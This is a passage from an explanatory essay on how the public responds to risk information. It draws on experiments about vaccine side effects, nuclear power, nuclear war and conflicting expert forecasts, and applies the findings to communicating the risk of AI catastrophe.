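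People thought the weak vaccine was riskier than the two effective ones, even when the side effects were identical. Doubling the side effects barely changed the perceived risk. But in a second experiment, with 541 participants, more side effects raised perceived risk and lowered intentions to vaccinate. One interpretation is that people judge risk by an overall feeling, so a vaccine they like for its benefits also seems safer. That would be a mistake if "risky" meant only the harm the vaccine does, but participants may reasonably have counted the higher risk of falling ill after taking a weak vaccine.

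For reporters, the most useful finding is that people who read a version omitting the vaccine's benefits rated it as riskier than one that protected perfectly, and were less willing to take it. The Communication Initiative notes that they rated its risk much like that of a vaccine with low effectiveness, so they evidently didn't assume it worked well. This bears on the results of Petersen and colleagues, whose transparent messages disclosed either good features or bad ones. A message that discloses only drawbacks is transparent but unbalanced, and one giving both might have reduced acceptance less. *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* reports a first experiment with 2,097 people in Britain, in which detailed information, including clinical trial results, made no significant difference to their beliefs about efficacy, their concerns about side effects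 or their intentions.

People may need help interpreting even an exact rate. Sudharsanan, Favaretti and colleagues, in *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions*, showed 8,998 American and British adults the clot rate of a hypothetical vaccine. Adding the words "very low risk" raised the share willing to take it by 3.0 percentage points, and adding a comparison with deaths in motor vehicles raised it by 2.4. Adding both raised it by 6.1 points, from about 65%, apparently because people then thought the vaccine was safer. It is less clear whether they also understood the risk better. "Very low risk" is a judgment, and the relevant comparison is with the risk from the illness, since people face the danger of car crashes whether or not they are vaccinated.

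A test with real television footage suggests that the interview with Ms C might do less harm than one would expect. Kuru, Stecula and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of scientific messages and narratives about vaccination*, showed 2,345 Americans news clips about the MMR vaccine. In one, a mother said that her son had suffered severe side effects and that she would not vaccinate her second child. On its own, this clip did not measurably change people's views or intentions. A clip of an expert presenting safety statistics made people see less risk. Some measures, but not all, suggested that the expert was less effective when the mother's story came first. The experiment took place during a large measles outbreak, when viewers may already have heard many such stories.

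### Is a fall in acceptance a mistake?

Petersen calls the hesitancy that follows disclosure "reason-based", meaning that people are responding to a real drawback and officials can still explain why vaccination is worthwhile. The direction of the change supports this view, because people who learn of a drawback they hadn't known about should like a vaccine a little less. But they may still react out of proportion to the drawback. For the older adults in the table, four clots against 1,600 admissions is no reason to refuse, so a large fall in acceptance among them would be an overreaction.

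It also matters what people believed beforehand. Suppose that in a group of 100, 60 people think the vaccine never causes clots and 40 think it causes one in every thousand injections. Their average estimate is 400 clots per million, a hundred times the true figure of 4. They all then read the true figure and believe it. Five of the 60 now decide against the vaccine, and three of the 40 decide to have it. Acceptance has fallen by two points, although everyone's estimate is now correct. A researcher who recorded only acceptance would conclude that disclosure had done harm. Recording only the average estimate would not reveal that 60 people had raised theirs.

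The autism experiments avoid this difficulty because any increase in belief in a link takes people further from the evidence. The experiments on invented diseases reduce it because participants have no prior opinion about dysomeria, although they do have a general attitude to vaccines. For real side effects, researchers have to ask participants beforehand what they believe, and few have done so.

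For *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (2025), Dries, McDowell and colleagues asked 601 Americans in September 2023 to rate how safe they thought COVID-19 vaccines were. Participants then read a statement that the vaccines were, or were not, linked to Bell's palsy, a paralysis of the face. Half of the statements acknowledged that the evidence was uncertain.

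People trusted a statement more when it agreed with what they already thought, but this link was weaker when the statement acknowledged uncertainty. For each standard deviation of extra agreement, trust in the information rose by 0.58 standard deviations without the acknowledgement and by about 0.24 with it. Acknowledging uncertainty raised trust among people who disagreed with the evidence and lowered it among people who agreed. A second experiment, with 1,001 Americans and evidence about hurricanes, showed the same pattern, and the acknowledgement almost removed the link between agreement and trust. The average effect of acknowledging uncertainty therefore depends on how many people in the audience already agree.

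Among people who had been told that there was no link to Bell's palsy, those confident in vaccine safety became more inclined to suspect one if the statement acknowledged uncertainty, even though they trusted that statement less. This shift was in the right direction, because weaker evidence for "no link" should leave more room for a link. Whether it was the right size is unknown, since participants rated their belief instead of giving probabilities. Still, the result is a reason not to treat trust as a measure of how well informed people's beliefs are.

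Much of this research measured intentions minutes after a single message. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* argues for following people for longer, because the benefits of openness may appear only when the facts change, as Batteux and colleagues found. An AI company that tells the public its systems are safe is in a similar position to the confident government spokesman, although the vaccine result may not carry over.

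A fact box for AI catastrophe is much harder to write. Some rows would have numbers, such as the results of a trial in which an AI system diagnosed patients, but the row for extinction could only give a range of expert opinion. Even that would be better than a list of AI's promises and dangers without rates, which gives readers as little information about likelihood as the interviews with Ms C and Mr D.

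Prior beliefs matter even more for AI risk, because the public's estimates of the chance of extinction vary so much with how researchers ask. An article that quotes a median estimate of 3% should slightly reassure a reader who had said 5% and greatly alarm one who had said one in 30 million. If an experimenter measures their concern only after they read the article, the two changes may cancel out, and the article will seem to have had no effect.

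## What has balanced information done to opinion on nuclear power and nuclear war?

Reactor accidents have happened, so people can compare their beliefs about the danger of nuclear power with past events. Nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war with each other, so estimates of that danger are almost as hard to check as estimates of AI catastrophe. Researchers have studied how information affects opinion on both nuclear power and nuclear war, but most measured trust, worry or policy preferences, and few asked people for a probability.

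### Informing readers instead of persuading them

Governments that want a new nuclear plant usually publish the arguments for it. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, tested whether official texts lose readers' trust when they also give the drawbacks. The researchers rewrote two texts to follow five rules: inform rather than persuade, present benefits and risks in line with the weight of evidence, disclose uncertainty, state the quality of the evidence, and correct likely misconceptions in advance. This kind of balance presents benefits beside harms without opposing speakers, so it is closer to a fact box than to equal-time balance.

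In April 2021, 1,959 British adults who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine read one of two texts. The persuasive one, adapted from the National Health Service website, called the vaccines "safe and effective" and listed minor side effects without their frequency. The balanced one gave the results of a typical trial and the frequency of common side effects, and said that nobody knew how long protection would last. The two groups trusted their texts about equally and were about equally willing to be vaccinated. Petersen and colleagues had found that disclosure reduced acceptance, but their messages gave the drawbacks without the benefits.

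The nuclear experiment had 1,034 British participants. The persuasive text, based on government policy documents, described nuclear power as reliable and low-carbon, and cited up to 10,000 construction jobs and the industry's commitment to cut building costs by 30%. The balanced text covered the same benefits but added that nuclear electricity costs more than renewable electricity and that safe operation and waste storage are difficult. It also gave cost ranges and described the evidence for the jobs figure as low-quality. Readers trusted the information in the balanced text more, by 0.17 standard deviations, and its unnamed producers more, by 0.20.

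Within those averages, supporters and opponents of nuclear power differed greatly. In Kerr and colleagues' regression, people whose view of nuclear power was one standard deviation more hostile than average trusted the balanced information about 0.46 standard deviations more than the persuasive information. For people equally far on the favourable side, the difference was close to zero. The vaccine experiment had the same pattern on a smaller scale, though the seventh of participants most enthusiastic about vaccines trusted the persuasive text slightly more. Dries and colleagues later found something similar when they varied only whether a statement acknowledged uncertainty.

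Sceptics may have trusted the balanced text more because admitting drawbacks is a sign of honesty. Or they may have liked seeing their own objections in it, since people tend to trust information they already agree with. The experiments can't separate these explanations because one official text argued for vaccines and the other for a nuclear plant. Testing a balanced version of an anti-nuclear leaflet would help. If the first explanation is right, everyone should trust it more than the original leaflet, including opponents of nuclear power.

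Readers of the persuasive text supported a new nuclear plant more than readers of the balanced text did, even though they trusted what they read less. Kerr and colleagues did not measure support beforehand or include a group that read nothing, so the persuasive text may have raised support, the balanced text may have lowered it, or both. As with vaccines, lower support need not be a mistake when the drawbacks are real. But the experiments mainly measured trust, anger and the urge to argue back, so we can't tell which readers ended up with more accurate beliefs about costs, waste or accidents.

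### Two deliberations with opposite results

A deliberative poll gives people more time to think than a short text does. The Stanford professor James Fishkin developed the method, in which a sample of citizens answer a questionnaire, study briefing materials that cover the competing options, discuss them in groups and answer again. According to *Nuclear Energy Policy and the National Deliberative Poll* (2014), Fishkin described Japan's 2012 poll on energy as the first deliberative poll that any government had commissioned before a national decision.

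The poll took place on 4 and 5 August 2012, 17 months after the Fukushima accident. About 285 people considered whether nuclear power should supply none, 15%, or 20% to 25% of Japan's electricity in 2030. Its share in 2010 was 26%. The Japan Times' *Nuclear option nixed by 50 on energy policy poll* (2012) reports that support for zero rose from 32.6% in the first survey to 41.1% after participants received study materials and 46.7% in the last survey, a net gain of about 40 people. Eco-Business' *Japan citizens favor zero nuclear in debate over energy options* reports that by the end 16% favoured the 15% option, 13% favoured the highest one, and the rest chose more than one.

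South Korea's public deliberation in 2017 ended in favour of finishing two nuclear reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6. Work on them had stopped under President Moon Jae-in, who wanted to phase out nuclear power, while a commission consulted the public. The commission interviewed 20,006 people by phone and had some 470 citizens take part in discussions over three months, as VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors* reports. In the final survey, 59.5% wanted to finish the reactors and 40.5% wanted to abandon them. The commission's head, Kim Ji-hyung, said that members had become increasingly convinced, and that many in their twenties and thirties had changed their views (Jung, 2017, *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project*). The recommendation was a setback for Moon's policy, but he had promised to respect it.

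Opinion shifted the same way in a later South Korean panel. In 2020, residents around the Wolseong nuclear plant considered whether to build more storage for its spent fuel. Support rose from 58.6% at the first meeting to 80% three weeks later, when the main discussions began, and ended at 81.4%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Wolseong Nuclear Plant Avoids Shutdown*.

So nearly all the change at Wolseong, and more than half of it in Japan, came before the final discussions. Reading the materials may have mattered more than discussing them. But neither poll seems to have had a control group that received no materials, and participants could follow the news and talk to their families in the meantime.

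The Japanese and South Korean panels answered different questions, so their results don't show that balanced information has no consistent effect, or that one panel got nuclear power wrong. The Japanese participants chose a national energy mix for 2030, soon after a disaster in their own country. The South Koreans decided whether to abandon two reactors on which the state had already spent money, and many of them cited a stable power supply as a reason to continue. The same person could sensibly support both an energy mix without nuclear power in Japan and completion of the reactors in South Korea.

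The Japanese participants also changed their priorities. On a scale up to 10, their average rating of the importance of safety rose from 8.88 to 9.27 and that of a stable energy supply from 7.66 to 8.05, while that of preventing global warming fell from 7.10 to 6.80 (The Asahi Shimbun, *Support for nuke-free Japan rises to 47% after voter discussions*). Yasunori Sone, who led the organising committee, thought many participants were still not convinced that nuclear plants were safe. A person who comes to care more about safety may turn against nuclear power without changing their estimate of the chance of an accident, and another may come to favour it more after wrongly concluding that accidents are impossible.

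The opposite results are evidence against the suspicion that balanced briefings always push people towards fear, or always towards whatever the government wants. They are of little use for judging calibration, because none of the reported figures is a probability.

### Checking beliefs against the accident record

A deliberative poll on nuclear power could measure calibration, at least roughly. Before and after deliberation, the organisers would ask participants how likely a severe accident is at one of a country's 50 reactors within 20 years, then compare the answers with the accident record.

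The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years in total (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year). Three power stations have had accidents that most people would call severe: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Fifty reactors running for 20 years add up to 1,000 reactor-years, so at the historical rate we would expect 0.15 accidents. The chance of at least one is then

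$$1 - e^{-0.15} \approx 14\%$$

Three accidents are too few to fix the rate precisely. The record is compatible with anything from about 3% to 35%, and the estimate also depends on how severe an accident must be to count. Leaving out Three Mile Island, which released little radiation, lowers the central figure to about 10%. Newer reactors may be safer, and a country with frequent earthquakes may face a higher risk. Even so, a participant who moved from 90% to 20% would clearly have moved closer to the evidence, as would one who moved from one in a million to 5%. The first might become more favourable to nuclear power and the second less so, and an organiser who recorded only their votes would see them move in opposite directions.

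### What The Day After changed

No such calculation is possible for a nuclear war, and the best-studied attempt to tell the public about one was a work of fiction. On 20 November 1983, about 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film on the American network ABC about the effects of a nuclear attack on ordinary people in Kansas and Missouri. According to *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012), campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons hoped the film would win converts. Conservatives feared it would cause panic, and the preacher Jerry Falwell demanded equal time for supporters of nuclear deterrence.

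The film was one-sided, but ABC followed it with speakers from both sides. Straight afterwards, it interviewed the secretary of state, George Shultz, who argued that the film's message was already the basis of American policy. A panel followed that included the astronomer Carl Sagan, who warned of the effects of nuclear war, and the conservative writer William F. Buckley, a fierce critic of the freeze movement. It is therefore hard to attribute any later change in opinion among viewers who stayed up to the film alone.

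Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed the dozens of studies that followed and found that people thought more about nuclear war for a few weeks, whether or not they had watched the film. In some studies viewers worried more, especially the less educated. People also became more pessimistic about the aftermath of an attack, including the food supply, medical care and their own chances of survival. But the film had essentially no effect on how likely they thought a war was, or on their views about arms control and defence spending. An earlier documentary, *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, had also raised anxiety without changing policy preferences.

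Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, reached a different conclusion about the probability of war. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, and found that estimates of the chance of war changed among both viewers and non-viewers. They therefore attribute the change to the publicity around the film as well as the film itself. Other events that month, such as the stalling of the superpowers' arms talks, could also have contributed.

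*Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) is the study least exposed to that problem. It used national phone surveys conducted on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after. Views of nuclear war and defence did not shift much, but support for President Reagan unexpectedly rose. Overpeck mentions a Time magazine poll that found the same rise, and in which more people thought nuclear war unlikely after watching. Shultz's interview may have helped, or viewers may have rallied to a leader when reminded of a danger. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a dissertation, found that watching had no effect on attitudes or behaviour. It also found that people who felt more control over political events were more likely to watch, so comparing viewers with non-viewers can mislead.

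National polls show a similar pattern in worry. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) compared answers to a question that pollsters asked repeatedly in 1983. The share of Americans who worried "a lot" about nuclear war was 51% in June, 59% in September and 60% in December. The rise to 59% came just after a Soviet jet shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, well before the film.

| Source | What was compared | Worry and other feelings | Estimated chance of war |
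|---|---|---|---|
| Fiske | Dozens of studies of the film | Somewhat stronger in some studies, for a few weeks | No real change |
| Schofield and Pavelchak | Household survey before and after | More passive and hopeless | Changed, for viewers and non-viewers |
| Overpeck, on a poll in Time | Opinion after watching | Not reported | More people thought war less likely |
| Powell | National polls through 1983 | 51%, then 59%, then 60% worried "a lot" | No rise after the film |

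Most of this evidence suggests that the film changed how bad people thought a nuclear war would be but had little effect on how likely they thought it was. That is a reasonable response, because the film showed what missiles would do to Kansas City but contained no evidence about whether anyone would launch them.

It was also reasonable for worry to rise. Suppose a viewer thought there was a one in three chance of nuclear war in their lifetime, the average answer in a Pittsburgh survey that Fiske cites, and a 70% chance that they would die if it came. By those estimates, their chance of dying in a nuclear war was about 23%. If the film persuaded them that 90% was more realistic than 70%, that chance rose to 30%, even though they thought war no more likely than before. A researcher who asked only about worry might conclude that the film had inflated people's estimates of the probability of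 war.

Powell describes a study by Diamond and Bachman of American high school seniors between 1975 and 1984, in which frequent worry about nuclear war was uncorrelated with the belief that annihilation was likely. Students who worried often tended to be interested in politics, while those who expected annihilation tended to be alienated from it.

None of this shows whether people's estimates were accurate to begin with. The average estimate was one in three in Pittsburgh and one in two in a Chicago survey. In a national Gallup poll, about half of Americans thought nuclear war within ten years was unlikely, yet Overpeck cites a 1981 poll in which three-quarters expected one within a few years. Differences in wording and date probably explain much of this spread, as they do in polls about AI.

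More than forty years without a nuclear war are only weak evidence about how high the risk was, as is a single AI deadline that passes without incident. If one person in 1983 had put the chance of a nuclear war by now at 2% and another had put it at one in three, the absence of war would favour the first forecast by only about 1.5 to 1. Near misses, such as the Soviet military's alarm over a NATO exercise in November 1983, add some evidence, but historians disagree about how close they came to war.

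### Nuclear winter

Three weeks before the film, on 30 October 1983, Sagan warned the public about "nuclear winter" in the newspaper supplement Parade. He and four colleagues had calculated that smoke and dust from a large nuclear war would block most sunlight and lower temperatures on land to about −25°C, killing crops and farm animals far from any target. Sagan published the theory there before it appeared in a scientific journal, hired a public relations firm and asked readers to write to the American and Soviet leaders.

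Powell finds no polling evidence that Americans then came to see nuclear war as more likely. Across the collected surveys, the share who considered it likely or inevitable averaged about 40% in 1982, 39% in 1983 and 23% by 1991. These averages mix questions with different deadlines, so they show only a broad trend. Many people already expected the worst from a nuclear war. In 1982, 53% said they would not want to survive an all-out one, and by 1985 the figure was 63%. The film and nuclear winter may have contributed to that increase, but the surveys can't separate their effects from each other or from those of other events in those years.

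Like the film, Sagan's theory is about how severe a nuclear war would be, but it could also affect how likely one is. If leaders believe that a nuclear attack would starve their own people even without retaliation, they have another reason not to launch one. A reader who accepted the theory might become more worried about the consequences of war and sensibly lower their estimate of its chance. Because a warning can reduce the risk it describes, the absence of a catastrophe doesn't prove that the warning was exaggerated.

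Attention to the risk of nuclear weapons has faded. Lytle and Karl (2020), in *Understanding Americans' Perceptions of Nuclear Weapons Risk and Subsequent Behavior*, surveyed more than 1,500 Americans and found that most do not think about this risk, although some experts believe an attack is more likely now than at the height of the Cold War. People may not dwell on a danger because they think it is small, because they feel powerless, or because nobody mentions it, so this finding alone does not show how much of the inattention is numbing.

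### From nuclear war to AI

Like nuclear war, AI catastrophe has no record, so a rise or fall in concern can't be checked against past events the way beliefs about reactors can. A study of AI messages should therefore ask separately how bad people think an AI catastrophe would be and how likely they think it is. A vivid article about an engineered pandemic may change the first answer a lot and the second hardly at all.

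Estimates of AI risk may be less stable than estimates of nuclear risk were in 1983. Nobody doubted that nuclear weapons could destroy cities, because they had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Many people do doubt that AI could kill everyone, and one of their main arguments is that nobody can explain how it would. A plausible account of how it might happen should raise the estimate of a reader who accepts that argument, but only modestly, since a plausible story can still be very unlikely. Most readers also have no settled estimate of AI risk, whereas Americans in 1983 had lived with the bomb for nearly forty years.

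If interest in AI catastrophe fades as quickly as interest in nuclear war did after the film, polls taken within days of a dramatic warning, like Politico's in September 2026, may record a temporary peak. The film also affected people who had not watched it. Similarly, when a story dominates the news for weeks, people who never read the original article still hear about it, so comparing readers with non-readers will understate the effect of the coverage.

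About a quarter of Americans in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders' warnings were marketing. The British experiments suggest that a government or AI company would probably earn more trust from these doubters if it gave the reasons for scepticism along with the reasons for alarm. It might also win less support for a costly measure such as halting training than it would with a warning alone. Losing that support would be harmful if the true risk is high. If the risk is low, the one-sided warning would have won support for the wrong policy, and nobody could detect the mistake from readers' trust or votes.

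## What do people conclude when experts give very different numbers?

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together two groups of experts, one concerned about AI and one sceptical. The concerned group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. If an article reports both numbers, a reader who wants a single estimate has to combine them, and reporters rarely explain how.

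In simple cases, probability theory settles the matter. If two studies measure the rate of the same disease in the same place, a reader who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, takes a weighted average. The weight of each study is the number of people it covered, and the reader's own earlier estimate counts as a third study:

$$\text{new estimate} = \frac{n_0 p_0 + n_1 p_1 + n_2 p_2}{n_0 + n_1 + n_2}$$

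A reader combining two studies should average their rates, weighting each by the number of people studied. An earlier estimate counts as another study, with a size that reflects how much the reader trusts it. For example, if two studies found 110 and 240 cases per million, a reader with no earlier view should settle on 175 if the studies were the same size, and on about 208 if the second was three times as large. If the studies were the same size, a reader who already believed the rate was 100, and trusted that belief as much as either study, should settle on 150. It should make no difference which result is more frightening or which one the reader saw last.

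### What shoppers made of two studies

Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1991), in *Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information*, used those same two rates in a survey of 646 adults recruited at a shopping mall in Greensboro, North Carolina. Participants imagined having to move to one of two areas, both with a lower risk of a disease than their present home. They saw two studies of the risk in Area A and one definite figure for Area B. A computer then adjusted the Area B figure until the participant found the two areas equally attractive.

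The typical participant roughly averaged the two numbers. When two studies showed 110 and 240 cases of nerve disease per million, the median answer was between 175 and 185, depending on how the researchers presented the studies. The mean answer varied much more, because a minority of participants accepted one study and ignored the other.

| Order of the two studies | Did participants learn which was newer? | Mean answer | Answered exactly 240 | Answered exactly 110 |
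|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110, then 240 | No | 191 | 13 of 58 | None |
| 240, then 110 | No | 170 | 1 of 29 | 4 of 29 |
| 110, then 240 | Yes, the second | 197 | 23 of 94 | None |
| 240, then 110 | Yes, the second | 159 | None | 18 of 74 |

Viscusi and colleagues conclude that perceived risk rises with ambiguity. Mean perceived risk was 178 when the two studies showed 150 and 200, and 191 when they showed 110 and 240. That comparison uses only the versions that put the higher risk last. Averaged over both orders, the mean for the wider pair was about 181 without dates and 178 with them, and the mean for the narrower pair was about 178 either way. So ambiguity itself added only 2% or 3% to the midpoint of 175, and hardly more for a wide gap than for a narrow one. The order of the studies made a much larger difference.

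Giving more weight to a newer study is sensible if methods have improved. Favoring the second study is harder to defend when neither has a date, although some participants may have assumed that the second was newer. In another part of the survey, participants learned that studies of lymph cancer averaged 130 cases per million. They gave higher answers when the highest estimate was 155 than when it was 135. Viscusi and colleagues think fear of the worst case explains much of the dislike of ambiguity.

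All these answers come from choices between places to live, so they reflect both what participants believed about the risk and how they felt about not knowing it. A participant who answered 240 may have thought 175 was the best guess but been willing to accept a known risk of 240 to avoid the uncertainty.

Three decades later, Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022) unexpectedly found a similar order effect in *Combining verbal forecasts*. They told about 160 British adults that one analyst gave a share price a 30% to 40% chance of rising and another gave it a 60% to 70% chance. Participants rated the chance from 1 to 10 after the first forecast, then again based on both. The final rating averaged 6.1 when the higher forecast came second and 4.7 when it came first. Some participants may have mistakenly rated only the second forecast, treated the second analyst as a judge of the first, or read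 the change between forecasts as a trend.

Giving two experts equal time can't avoid this problem, because one of them has to come last. If readers of an article about AI behave like these participants, many will estimate a higher risk when the concerned expert is quoted last.

### Does the higher estimate always pull harder?

In survey results published in 1997, Viscusi reported that when sources gave different assessments of an environmental risk, people gave the higher one far more weight than a Bayesian would, whether it came from government or industry. Viscusi called this reaction alarmist and suggested that it might explain why the public overreacts to highly publicised risks. A 1999 study found the same tendency, especially when the experts disagreed, but smokers were more likely than non-smokers to average the two assessments.

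Believing the higher estimate can be reasonable when it comes from a company, because a company that admits its product is dangerous is speaking against its own interest. That argument doesn't apply when industry gives the lower figure and government the higher one, so someone who believes the higher figure in both cases is responding to its size.

The economist Trudy Cameron found no such pull in an experiment on climate change. In Cameron (2002), *Updating Subjective Risks in the Presence of Conflicting Information*, 608 American students gave their best guess at the average local temperature in 2011–2020, along with a high and a low guess. They then saw two invented forecasts, one attributed to government scientists and the other to environmental groups, and guessed again. Cameron varied the forecasts at random. The government scientists' forecast was 65.5°F or 66.5°F, and the environmental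 groups' was 66.5°F or 69.5°F, against a recent average of 63.5°F.

In the simplest model of the second guesses, students gave their own first guess a weight of about 0.43 and each of the two forecasts a weight of about 0.29. The environmental groups' forecast was usually higher than the other and never lower, but it got no more weight. The average guess barely changed, from 66.6°F to 66.7°F, but the guesses moved closer together, with their standard deviation falling from 2.8 to 1.9 degrees.

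The students didn't strictly follow Bayes' rule either. Under that rule, a forecast with a narrow range should count for more than one with a wide range, but the weights Cameron estimated didn't fit the formula. The students also relied more on their own first guess when the two forecasts were further apart. Cameron calls this ambiguity aversion, though people can disregard experts who disagree without minding uncertainty. She estimated that this tendency was 80% stronger in women than in men. Women also gave more weight to both outside sources, while students who considered themselves well informed about the environment gave them less.

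These results may differ from Viscusi's because the tasks were different. The shoppers were choosing where to live, with their own health at stake, whereas the students were forecasting the weather in a distant decade. The students had also just written down their own guesses, which may have made them more committed to those answers. Neither sample is representative, so it is unclear which pattern is more common.

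Both patterns could appear among readers of the same article about AI. Those with no view may lean towards 20%, especially if it comes last. Those who already have a view may decide that the experts don't know and keep their view. Cameron points out that the second reaction helps anyone who wants to obscure the evidence, since publicising a dissenting forecast can be enough to make people discount the others. Experts really do disagree about AI catastrophe, and a reader who discounts both groups may be left with an estimate of one in 30 million that has no clear basis.

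### Experts who disagree and experts who are vague

An editor could report the same uncertainty without showing any disagreement by writing that experts put the risk between 0.12% and 20%. In *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict*, Smithson (2015) distinguishes imprecision, where one expert gives a range, from conflict, where two experts give different figures.

*Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) reports three studies in which participants generally preferred two vague messages that agreed over two equally informative messages that conflicted. They also thought conflicting sources less credible. But when the outcome was bad, their preferences split almost evenly, so it is doubtful that readers would much prefer vague warnings about AI over conflicting ones.

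The preference also depends on whether people see the alternatives together. In *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, participants chose between a certain small sum of money and a chance of a larger one. They were about as willing to gamble when one source put the chance of winning at 25% and another at 75% as when they learned only that it was between 25% and 75%. When participants chose directly between those two gambles, they overwhelmingly avoided the one with conflicting sources. Someone reading a single article is more like the participants who did not compare the two gambles, and may treat the two quoted figures as the ends of a range.

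There is some evidence that people's best estimates fall near the middle of a range. Smithson reanalysed data from 24 countries in which participants read sentences from a UN climate report containing phrases such as "very unlikely", then gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the scientists meant. In three-quarters of cases, the best estimate was within five percentage points of the midpoint between the lowest and highest. For our pair, the midpoint is about 10%. However, a five-point margin is too coarse to be much use for small probabilities, since 0.12% and 5% would count as almost the same answer.

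### When "likely" meets "likely"

Many experts avoid numbers and say that an AI catastrophe is "possible" or "unlikely". Readers seem to combine verbal forecasts differently from numerical ones. Mislavsky and Gaertig's *Combining Probability Forecasts* reports eight experiments with 7,334 people. Participants generally stayed at about 60% when two advisers both gave a 60% chance, but many concluded that an event was "very likely" when both advisers called it "likely". The researchers tested several explanations but found no strong evidence for any of them, according to Chicago Booth's *More People Will Buy Insurance If You Reframe the Odds*.

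Teigen and colleagues suspected that a phrase's effect depends on whether it points towards the event or away from it. They compared "a chance", which participants on average took to mean 42%, with "not completely certain", which they took to mean 52%. When a second analyst also said "a chance", the average rating of how likely the share price was to rise went up from 5.9 to 6.8 out of 10. When a second analyst also said "not completely certain", the rating fell from 5.5 to 5.0, even though that phrase suggests the higher probability.

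The same happened when people heard two different phrases. In an experiment with 920 people, estimates averaged 50% when people judged "a chance" and "rather likely" separately, but 54% when they heard both about the same company. For "rather unlikely" and "not completely certain", the average was 40% and the combined estimate was 33%. So if two experts each say there is "a chance" that AI will wipe out humanity, readers may be more alarmed than if they had heard only one. If two experts say it is "not certain", readers may be reassured, even if all four experts have the same number in mind.

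Someone combining expert estimates is sometimes right to go beyond their average. Suppose two researchers both start at 5%, and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 10%. Each piece multiplies the odds by about 2.1, so someone who learns of both should multiply the original odds by 2.1 twice, which gives a probability of about 19%. If both researchers had raised their estimates because of the same paper, the combined estimate would still be 10%.

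People can notice this distinction when it is obvious. In *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, Strueder and Windschitl asked participants to judge a tennis pair's chances from the forecasts of two scouts. Either both scouts had watched both players, or each had watched a different one. Participants moved further beyond the scouts' forecasts when the scouts had separate evidence, whether the forecasts were in words or numbers. Readers of news stories about AI rarely learn whether two worried experts reached their views separately or from the same few books and arguments. In the second case, their agreement provides little additional evidence.

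### Five answers from one pair of numbers

It is unclear what a reader should conclude from 20% and 0.12%. Nobody can count the cases behind either figure, as one can with two studies of a disease, so the weights in the Bayesian formula are unknown. Even if the reader gives the two groups equal weight, the answer depends on which kind of average they use.

The plain average is

$$\frac{20\% + 0.12\%}{2} \approx 10\%$$

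The alternative is to convert the probabilities to odds, take their geometric mean (the square root of their product) and convert back. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25, and 0.12% is odds of about 0.0012, so

$$\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.0012} \approx 0.0173, \qquad \frac{0.0173}{1 + 0.0173} \approx 1.7\%$$

| How the reader combines the figures | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|
| Assumes the worst | 20% |
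| Takes the plain average | 10% |
| Takes the geometric mean of the odds | 1.7% |
| Sides with the sceptics | 0.12% |
| Ignores both groups | Whatever it was before |

The plain average is right for someone who thinks that one of the groups has the correct probability and that each group is equally likely to be right. But it barely reflects how confident the sceptics are. If they lowered their figure tenfold, to 0.012%, the average would still be 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds would fall from 1.7% to about 0.5%. Someone who thinks the sceptics have good reasons for being so sure will find it hard to accept that the average barely changes.

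The geometric mean of the odds also gives the same result whether a reader accounts for new evidence before or after combining the forecasts. Suppose the reader learns something that is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Doubling each group's odds and then combining them gives 3.4%, as does combining first and then doubling. With the plain average, doubling first gives 17% and averaging first gives 18%. Defenders of the plain average reply that the concerned group gave the new fact a higher probability and should therefore be trusted more. If the reader raises that group's weight accordingly, both orders give 18%.

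*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post arguing for the plain average, raises a more serious objection to the geometric mean of the odds, which can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Imagine three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of the odds gives each event about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. Estimates for extinction, permanent disempowerment and neither might also not add up to 100% if each were combined separately this way.

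Smithson shows that even using the midpoint of a range as an estimate requires an assumption about where the range came from. A bookmaker who thought the chance was 0.15% and built in a profit margin of about 20 points would quote limits of 0.12% and 20%. Nobody produced these AI estimates that way, but the example shows why the midpoint of a range isn't necessarily the best estimate.

Ordinary readers who combine the figures at all probably use something like the plain average. The plain average of 110 and 240 is 175 and the geometric mean is about 162, and the typical shopper answered 175 or a little more. But 240 is only about twice 110, while 20% is 167 times 0.12%. None of these experiments tested a gap anywhere near that large, and some people may dismiss one figure as absurd because the two are so far apart.

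A reporter who quotes both figures without combining them leaves readers free to settle on any estimate from 0.12% to 20% and to say that the article supports it. The reporter could instead give the median for a larger group of experts, so that readers can at least see how the estimates were combined. Using the median is also a choice of method, though, and readers can't tell from it how well informed each expert is.

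### What would count as overreacting?

An estimate near the higher figure can be justified. If the study that found 240 cases per million had covered ten times as many people as the one that found 110, the right estimate would be 228. A reader overreacts by giving the higher figure more weight than its evidence deserves. The quality of the evidence on AI catastrophe is in dispute, so neither an estimate of 10% nor one of 1.7% is clearly an overreaction. But someone who had only the two expert figures to go on and settled on an estimate above 20% would have overreacted.

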